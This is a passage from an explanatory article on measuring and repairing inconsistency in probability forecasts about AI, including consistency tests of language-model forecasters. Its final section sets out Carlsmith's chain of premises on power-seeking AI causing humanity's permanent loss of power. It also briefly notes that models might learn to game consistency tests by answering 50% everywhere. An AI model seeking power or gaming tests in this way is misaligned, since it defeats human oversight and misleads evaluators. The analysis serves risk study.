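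A second measure allows for noise. It assumes that a forecaster runs 400 simulated futures and reports the share in which each event happens, and it flags a set of forecasts only if their inconsistency is too large to blame on chance. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 59% for its opposite just pass.

### Eight forecasts, checked one by one

In this invented set of forecasts from one person, a "giant run" means training an AI model with at least 100 times the computing power used for any model so far. As before, AGI includes the ability to do AI research.

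| | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giant run by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| 2 | No giant run by the end of 2028 | 45% |
| 3 | Automated AI research by the end of 2030 | 30% |
| 4 | The same, given a giant run | 45% |
| 5 | The same, given no giant run | 15% |
| 6 | Giant run and automated AI research, by the dates above | 20% |
| 7 | AGI by the end of 2030 | 35% |
| 8 | AGI by the end of 2035 | 30% |

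- **Opposites (1 and 2).** 60% + 45% = 105%, which is five points too many.
- **Deadlines (7 and 8).** AGI falls from 35% to 30% when it gets five more years.
- **Milestones (3 and 7).** AGI, at 35%, is more likely than the automated research it includes, at 30%.
- **Two events (1, 3 and 6).** The joint forecast has to lie between 0% and 30%, so 20% passes.
- **Conditional (1, 4 and 6).** 60% × 45% = 27%, so the joint forecast of 20% is seven points too low, even though it passed the previous test.
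- **Both branches (1, 3, 4 and 5).** 60% × 45% + 40% × 15% = 33%, against a stated 30%.

A bettor can exploit the conditional violation too. The seller of a ticket on a conditional forecast refunds its price if the condition fails. The bettor buys the joint ticket for 20 cents, sells the conditional ticket for 45 cents, and sells 45% of a ticket on the giant run for 27 cents, which leaves 52 cents. If the run doesn't happen, the bettor refunds 45 cents. If it does, the bettor owes 45 cents on the run, and the joint and conditional tickets cancel out. The profit is 7 cents either way.

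Rounding could account for some of these violations. All eight forecasts are multiples of 5%, so each may be up to 2.5 points away from what the person believes. Such rounding can create a guaranteed profit of at most 2.5 cents per dollar staked, and the first three violations are exactly at that limit. For example, someone whose real probabilities are 57.5% and 42.5% and who rounds both up will report 60% and 45%. The "both branches" gap is well within what rounding could produce.

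The conditional violation is too large to be explained by rounding. Even if the person believes 57.5% for the giant run and 42.5% for automated research given the run, the joint probability should be 24.4%, which rounds to 25%, not 20%. The organiser should ask about this violation first. The test doesn't show whether the 20% is too low or the 45% too high. The next section covers how to repair the set.

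### Today's forecast and next year's

Unlike the others, the last rule in the opening table compares a forecast with later ones that don't exist yet. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance. They think a set of tests next year has a 30% chance of going well. If it does, they expect to raise their forecast to 70%, and otherwise to lower it to 35%. Their expected forecast after the tests is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 35% = 45.5%, so they already have reason to think 40% is too low.

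Philosophers have also constructed sure-loss bets for this rule, but many of them doubt that it always holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who has just taken a drug that will make them believe they can fly. They shouldn't believe it now just because they know they will in an hour. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to get carried away after the next impressive product launch shouldn't adopt that later forecast now.

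The rule also applies only to probabilities, whereas most headlines about AI forecasts are about median dates. Someone who gives a 60% chance to arrival in 2030 and a 40% chance to arrival in 2050 has a median of 2030. If they will learn next year which date is right, their expected future median is 2038, even though their forecast is consistent. So ESPAI's HLMI date moving earlier in each of the three rounds after the first doesn't show that researchers were slow to react to the evidence.

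Testing the rule properly takes many before-and-after pairs of probabilities. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models' reasoning by checking whether a model's starting probability predicts which way that probability will move. The starting probability shouldn't predict this if a forecaster responds only to new evidence. If high starting probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is reinforcing its initial view.

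### Automated checks on AI forecasters

Most large consistency tests have used language models, because people tire of answering hundreds of overlapping questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models with 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than the cut-off.

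| Check | Material | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same question, reworded | 104 questions, three rewordings each | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 50 questions, five years each | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule check compares two ways of calculating the chance of A and B together: P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 improved much less on this check than on the others, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models get better. But the failure rates aren't directly comparable. The first two checks count a gap of more than 20 points as a failure. The Bayes check takes the square root of the gap first, so any gap of more than 4 points counts as a failure.

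Instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together cut its failure rate on opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its failure rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule increase may be noise, since that check used only 51 sets of questions, but the model clearly hadn't become more consistent in general.

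Paleka and colleagues built a larger system that writes its own tests:

1. It collects questions with known answers, 242 of them from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and 1,000 written by a language model from news articles.
2. A model rates how sensibly pairs of questions go together. This weeds out combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
3. A model writes the combined questions. One asks whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management *and* Canada will adopt a national AI policy, both before 2028.
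4. Another model call rejects combinations with faulty logic.
5. The forecaster answers each question separately, and the system scores the answers on ten rules.

These questions had resolved, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the size of their violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

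| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two events together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Both branches | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are respectable, but they partly reflect general model ability. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the ten checks added only a little. The study also covered few forecasters, all language models from 2024. A low violation score is therefore some evidence of skill, but results on a single check can mislead.

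### What forcing consistency did to accuracy

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model a question and some logically related ones, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. For two wordings of the same question, the adjusted answer is the logarithmic pool of the original two. The table shows results on news questions after four rounds of adjustment.

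| Rule enforced | Failures on that rule, before and after | Brier score (0.185 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 43% → 9% | 0.201 |
| Same question, reworded | 27% → 3% | 0.175 |
| Both branches | 27% → 20% | 0.173 |

The researchers saw no reliable gain in accuracy. Enforcing the rule on opposites made the forecasts worse and raised failures on the "two events" rule from 20% to 65%. The small gains in the other two rows may come from averaging several answers, which often helps even when the answers are consistent.

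A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many checks. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules on opposites, rewordings and both branches. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass consistency tests might learn such tricks.

Training has had mixed effects on consistency so far. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast and then ran the same ten checks. The profit a bettor could guarantee from its violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "two events" rule, but the model got worse on opposites. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) penalised small models for permitting sure-loss bets. This removed the incoherence and made the models more accurate about facts, although part of the improvement on opposites came from a separate penalty for poor calibration. The gain in accuracy about known facts may not carry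 over to forecasts.

### Newer models and the effect of the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar ran their test on 15 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about the next day's return, using a separate session for each event. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 81.7% to the two ranges combined.

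The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models were asked for forecasts to four decimal places, so rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216.

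The researchers then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B:

- Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Adding a note in which the user guessed "around 70%" made it much worse, and so did a note saying that the user felt optimistic. Even a remark about a phone battery at 70% had an effect.
- A relevant news headline also increased incoherence.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.
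- Adding questions about two stocks or several days together increased incoherence.

Stock returns are a very different subject from AI, but the last result is still a bad sign for AI forecasts, because the interesting questions about AI are mostly about how events are related. The first result suggests that putting related questions on one page is an easy improvement, but the answers are then weaker evidence of whether the forecaster had a consistent view beforehand.

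These tests work just as well on questions that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of questions that resolve by 2028. A GPT-4o forecaster failed 49% of the checks comparing an event with its opposite and 66% of the checks on conditional forecasts, but only 7% of the checks where one event guarantees another.

### Coherent but wrong, incoherent but harmless

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that a test based on de Finetti's theorem is exhaustive, meaning that a set of answers that passes it would also pass any other test of rationality applied to the same answers. But forecasters with very different beliefs can pass. If one is certain that AGI will arrive in 2031 and another is certain that it never will, both are coherent, though at least one is wrong. An incoherent forecaster can also be more accurate than a coherent one. If AGI arrives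 by 2035, someone who gave that a 60% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening will have been far more accurate than someone who gave it 5% and 95%.

A crowd's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even if each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a website's users give AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and a 35% chance by 2040. Optimists may have answered the first question and sceptics the second, or many users may have updated their 2035 forecast after a major model release and forgotten to update their 2040 one. The gap between ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL dates is harder to explain this way, because AI Impacts assigned those questions at random.

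The pooling rule can also create violations. If the same people answer every question, a linear pool with fixed weights preserves all the rules that don't involve conditional forecasts. Medians can break the rule on exclusive scenarios, as in the earlier example where three medians added up to 30%, but not the rules on deadlines and milestones. If everyone gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median for the later date will be at least as high too. When a crowd's median breaks one of those two rules, either different people answered the two questions or some individuals contradicted themselves. The organiser can find out which by running the tests on each person's answers before pooling them.

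## Making inconsistent forecasts consistent

Pooling can create contradictions that appear in none of the individual forecasts. Suppose three experts each divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, exactly one of which must happen.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
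| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool, one scenario at a time | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 88% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Here the organiser can simply divide each median by 0.9. There is no such shortcut when the questions overlap in more complicated ways.

The linear pool stays coherent in this example, but only because the experts meet two conditions that Predd and colleagues discuss in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008): each expert is coherent, and each answers every question. Real panelists often skip questions. An example in Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues' *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* shows what can happen then:

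| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | – |
| Bob | 60% | – | 40% |
| Chris | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

None of the three forecasters contradicts themselves, but their average forecasts make "A and B" twice as likely as B alone. Weighting forecasts by recency can cause the same problem, because the people with the newest forecasts on one question may have the oldest on another.

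### Finding the nearest coherent set

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed a general repair in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006): change the forecasts as little as possible until they obey the rules of probability. If the stated forecasts are sᵢ, the repaired forecasts pᵢ are the coherent set with the smallest

Σ(pᵢ − sᵢ)²

Mathematicians call this a projection. In the example above, it leaves A at 67.5% and moves both B and "A and B" to 15%. If every forecaster answers every question coherently, it gives the same result as the linear pool.

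The simplest case has two deadlines. Someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. The nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%, and its total Brier score is better in every possible outcome:

| AGI arrives | Total score for 50% and 40% | Total score for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| 2031–2035 | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505 |
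| Later or never | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

We can see why this works by plotting the 2030 forecast on one axis and the 2035 forecast on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The pair (0.5, 0.4) lies just outside. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome, so the move improves the score whatever happens, by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.005 here.

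Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the general result that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. They also prove that no other set scores better than a coherent set whatever happens. Their proof assumes a finite list of events and a total score that adds up the scores for the separate events. The scoring rule must be continuous and proper (it rewards honest reporting), like the Brier score. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs relax the assumption about adding scores.

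The guarantee covers only the total score. If AGI arrives by 2030, the repaired 2030 forecast scores worse than the original (0.3025 against 0.25), so the repair makes the forecast less accurate for a planner who cares only about 2030. This may be why forcing a small language model to give consistent answers about opposites made its forecasts worse in the previous section's experiment.

The best way to make inconsistent forecasts consistent also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 80%, 30% and 2% to three scenarios, exactly one of which must happen.

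| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Repaired for the Brier score | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Repaired for the log score | 74.6% | 23.9% | 1.5% |

The Brier repair subtracts about the same number of percentage points from each forecast, which reduces the smallest one to zero. If the third scenario is a catastrophe, the repaired forecasts give it no chance of happening, although the original forecasts gave it a small one. The log-score repair shifts all three log-odds equally, so it can't reduce a small probability to zero.

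### The eight forecasts, repaired

The previous section left eight forecasts from one person with several contradictions. This is the nearest coherent set by squared distance:

| Event | Stated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Giant run by the end of 2028 | 60% | 56.7% |
| No giant run | 45% | 43.3% |
| Automated AI research by the end of 2030 | 30% | 31.2% |
| The same, given a giant run | 45% | 43.2% |
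| The same, given no giant run | 15% | 15.6% |
| Giant run and automated AI research | 20% | 24.5% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 35% | 31.2% |
| AGI by the end of 2035 | 30% | 31.2% |

No forecast moves by more than five points, but the repaired set implies that AGI has no chance of arriving between 2031 and 2035, and that AI research has no chance of being automated by 2030 unless AGI also arrives by then. Both implications are strange, and the person stated neither. They arise because projection changes the forecasts only enough to satisfy the rules, so two forecasts in the wrong order end up equal. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover this set, because two of the forecasts are conditional.

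With several forecasters, the organiser must also choose whether to repair or pool first. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that the order can matter. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035, and another gives 20% and 40%. Averaging their forecasts first gives 35% and 40%, which needs no repair. Repairing the first person's forecasts to 45% for both dates and then averaging gives 32.5% and 42.5%.

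### How repair did on real forecasts

Human forecasts often need correcting. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the probabilities of simple and combined weather events, and none of the students gave coherent answers.

Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts can take an impractical amount of computing, because it requires working out which complicated combinations of events are possible. Predd and colleagues therefore made small groups of forecasts consistent, such as A, B and "A and B", one group at a time, and cycled through the groups until the numbers settled. This took about ten seconds for 1,598 stock-market events on a 1 GHz computer, whereas an earlier method took hours. The result may not be fully coherent, but no step can worsen the total Brier score.

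They tested the method on 160 people, each of whom had forecast 10 simple events and 24 combinations. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Subject | Raw answers | Each person repaired | Linear pool | Panel pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
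| Basketball game 2 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing the panel's forecasts improved on the linear pool by 3% to 14%. The theorem guarantees that repair will help, so the experiment only measures how much. The gain was largest for stocks, where the raw answers were worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Better forecasters may gain less from repair.

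A second measure is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't, and it comes with no such guarantee. On this measure, the repaired panel beat the raw answers on four subjects and tied on the fifth. But repairing each person's answers separately did better than the repaired panel on four of the five.

### Giving contradictory forecasters less weight

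Coherence weighting uses the size of a person's contradictions to decide how much their forecast counts. Unlike weighting by track record, it needs no resolved questions, which makes it attractive for forecasts of advanced AI. One common formula is

weight = e^(−β × d)

where d is the distance from a person's answers to the nearest coherent set, and β sets how harsh the penalty is. The forecaster who gave 50% and 40% for the two deadlines has d = 0.071. With β = 10, this person counts about half as much as someone with no contradictions.

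Wang and colleagues tested ways of making forecasts consistent in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), using nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by measures of their likely credibility made the adjusted forecasts significantly more accurate than adjusting them without weights, and took about as long to run.

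Karvetski and colleagues ran two smaller experiments with 58 psychology students and 60 general-knowledge topics. On each topic, the students gave probabilities for four statements, for example:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the moon.

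*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports that repairing inconsistent forecasts and giving less weight to the people who made them improved on the plain average by up to 30%. The extra statements also help identify people who say 50% when they mean "no idea". Someone who gives 50% to Armstrong, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to either of them is inconsistent, because the first two probabilities should add up to the third. With β = 10, this person's weight falls to about 6%.

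*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these answers to find out why weighting works. The researchers first made each person's answers consistent, so any further gain had to come from the weights. The best version cut the average error by 21.4%. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% because they measured error as the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, which rewards overconfidence.

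Weighting worked better when other topics separated the related statements than when students saw them together. People who know that Armstrong was first will answer coherently in any order, but people who are guessing have to remember what they said 60 questions ago, so consistency across separated questions is a sign of knowledge. Putting related questions on one page made a language model more coherent in the previous section, but it would also make coherence a weaker sign of knowledge.

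A person's coherence on one topic is also a weak guide to their accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small in the spaced experiment and almost absent in the grouped one. Heavy weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, because people can be coherent and wrong. For example, someone who is certain that Aldrin was the first to walk on the moon can give perfectly coherent answers.

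Giving more weight to consistent forecasters is riskier for long-range AI forecasts than for questions some people can already answer, such as who walked on the moon first. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and people with a simple, confident theory may find it easiest to be consistent. A mild penalty for contradictions seems reasonable for these forecasts, but a harsh one could let a few dogmatists determine the result.

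### Markets that keep all prices consistent

A combinatorial prediction market prevents contradictions instead of repairing them afterwards. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed letting people bet on any combination of a set of events. A computer program, the market maker, calculates every price from a single joint distribution and accepts bets from anyone who disagrees with a price.

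Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who changes the probability of an outcome from p to x receives b × ln(x/p) if that outcome happens, where b sets the size of the stakes. This payoff is negative if the trader lowered the probability. Traders therefore expect to profit by moving the probabilities towards what they believe. If the market starts with N equally likely outcomes, the market maker can lose at most b × ln(N).

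Suppose the market starts with a 60% chance of a giant run, and the chance of automated AI research is 45% with a run and 15% without one. Each trade below starts from those prices.

| Trade | Giant run | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 33% |
| Raise the giant run to 80% | 80% | 39% |
| Raise automated research to 50% | 65.5% | 50% |
| Raise automated research given a run from 45% to 60% | 60% | 42% |

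Automated research is more likely after a giant run, so raising its probability to 50% also raises the probability of the run. With b = 100 points, the last trade gains 28.8 points if both events happen, loses 31.8 if the run happens without automated research, and is void if there is no run. This trade doesn't change the probability of the run. According to *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule with this property. An expert on AI research can therefore bet on how likely automated research is after a run without also moving the forecast for computing power.

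*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) puts the limit for markets that list every combination of outcomes at about 20 related yes-or-no events, which already have over a million combinations. The paper instead uses a Bayesian network, which stores only the direct links between events and stays fast as long as those links aren't too dense.

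IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded two large trials. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had about 100 claims at a time and 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) reports over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. Small payments for activity caused large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

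The technology worked, but it is less clear what the combinatorial part added. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% better than current accuracy benchmarks. It doesn't name the benchmarks or separate the effect of linking the questions from the effect of having a large crowd. Trading was also thin. At 200 forecasts a day, each question got one about every four days on average, and 800 questions form 319,600 pairs, so traders can have examined only a small fraction of the possible links. The prices were consistent with each other whether or not anyone had thought about how the events were related. SciCast was no longer live by the time of a talk by Twardy (2018), who had worked on both markets.

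The big commercial markets rarely work this way. According to *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), Kalshi and Polymarket usually handle combined bets through separate markets or by asking dealers for a quote. In a sample of Kalshi markets, the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events. Some quotes broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

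Rana and colleagues propose a market maker that stores one number for each event and one for each pair of events, which is 210 numbers for 20 events. It worked in simulations and on past Kalshi data. But when three or more events depend on each other in ways the pairs don't capture, it can only approximate that dependence.

### When to ask the forecaster instead

Mechanical repair spreads the correction over several answers, as if each were slightly wrong, but often only one answer is wrong. For example, a forecaster might mean to give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, but type 4% instead of 40%.

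| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Total Brier score if AGI arrives in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | 10% | 25% | 4% | 1.494 |
| Repaired | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 1.472 |
| As intended | 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.933 |

The repair guarantees only a tiny improvement, and it makes the careful 25% forecast worse. A short email to the forecaster would have produced 25 times the improvement. An organiser can give more trusted answers extra weight in the projection, but must already know where the mistake probably is.

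Contradictions can also reveal problems with the questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median chance that machines could do every task within 20 years was 30%, but the median chance that they could do every occupation was 2%. Projection would set both to 16%, which would hide the effect of the wording. No respondent can explain the gap, because each answered only one of the two questions. The survey team could ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference.

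For a small panel, it is probably best to show each person their contradictions and what their other answers imply, then let them decide which number to change. The person who made the eight forecasts, for example, may have misread the conditional question, or may realise they had never considered how the events are connected. Mechanical repair makes more sense for thousands of respondents, or for old surveys whose respondents can't be reached. In those cases, the organiser should also publish the original answers so that readers can see which numbers changed and by how much.

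## Chains, conditional trees and networks of forecasts

Some questions are too large to judge directly, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe within fifty years. A forecaster can split such a question into steps, estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is an undisputed rule of probability. Problems arise when people estimate the steps, and they get worse when an organiser combines several people's estimates.

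### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, such as scientific research or political strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they model fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. These are the "strategic systems" in the table.

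| By 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
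| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically worsens humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, because his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

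Readers can substitute their own numbers. Someone who now considers the first premise certain gets 7.9% if the other figures stay the same. Those figures may change too, because systems that arrive earlier leave less time to solve the problem in the third premise.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, published twelve people's reviews of the report. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows six of the reviewers' estimates, with the premises in the same order.

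| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

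Unlike the overall numbers, the chain shows where people disagree. Thorstad thinks the first premise more likely than Carlsmith does, and almost all of the gap between their overall estimates comes from premises 3 and 5, where Thorstad's figures are 400 and 80 times lower. Thorstad (2026) gives part of the reason in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful for reaching them. Thorstad also argues that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

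### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. He was one of two reviewers who worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", a name for several mistakes that make the estimate from a long chain too low.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the fallacy with an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and put his chance at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

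One mistake is failing to condition on the earlier steps. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than most people thought at the start, so the chance of surviving the fifth should go up. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver probably pictured the late primaries with his existing beliefs about Trump rather than the beliefs he would hold after watching Trump succeed.

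People also hesitate to write down high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention with them. Anyone who has read about overconfidence may be uneasy about that 90%. But a forecaster who never assigns a step more than 90% can lower any estimate by adding steps. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%.

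The last problem is that the event can happen even if a step fails. For example, a laboratory might build strategic systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise.

Carlsmith anticipated these objections. He tested whether the number of steps mattered by recasting the argument with three premises, and got 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%, close to the original. He admitted this check was weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. When he posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online, he told a critic that he didn't think such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

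He also argued that a forecast with few steps can hide how many things have to happen. A forecaster in the same discussion agreed, and said that good forecasters often break geopolitical questions into steps. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a clash between two countries leading to war, and working through the steps makes their estimates lower and more accurate.

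Other critics think the chain describes the wrong event. Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report should examine how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, similarly thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If survival requires ten independent safeguards to hold and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of survival is only about 35%.

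That framing has its own bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Someone who gives every route at least 5% reaches a total of at least 100% after listing twenty mutually exclusive routes.

The objection is therefore a good reason to check how people filled in a chain, but not to reject chains altogether. An organiser can ask each person for the overall probability before showing them the steps, then ask them to explain any large gap between that answer and the product of their probabilities for the steps.

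### Averaging before or after multiplying

Combining several people's chains can introduce another error, even if each person has conditioned properly. Suppose two forecasters both treat events A and B as independent:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Forecaster 2 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Averaging their joint probabilities gives 41%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 50% × 50% = 25%.

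The second calculation is wrong because A and B are no longer independent once we are unsure which forecaster to believe. If A happens, that is evidence for forecaster 1, so the weights on the two forecasters should move from 50:50 to 90:10. The chance of B given A is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and the chance of both is 50% × 82% = 41%. Multiplying the averages skips this update, so the organiser, rather than the forecasters, has failed to condition B on A.

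For two steps, the size of the error is the covariance between people's answers:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

In this example, that is 0.41 = 0.25 + 0.16. Multiplying the averages gives too low a result when people who give high answers on one step tend to give high answers on the other, and too high a result when they tend to give low answers on the other. If one forecaster said 90% and 10% and the other said 10% and 90%, both joint forecasts would be 9%, but the averages would still multiply to 25%. The error also grows with the length of the chain. If one forecaster gives 90% for each of six steps and the other gives 10% for each, averaging their joint forecasts gives 27%, while multiplying the averages gives 1.6%.

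Nine of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave usable figures for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%.

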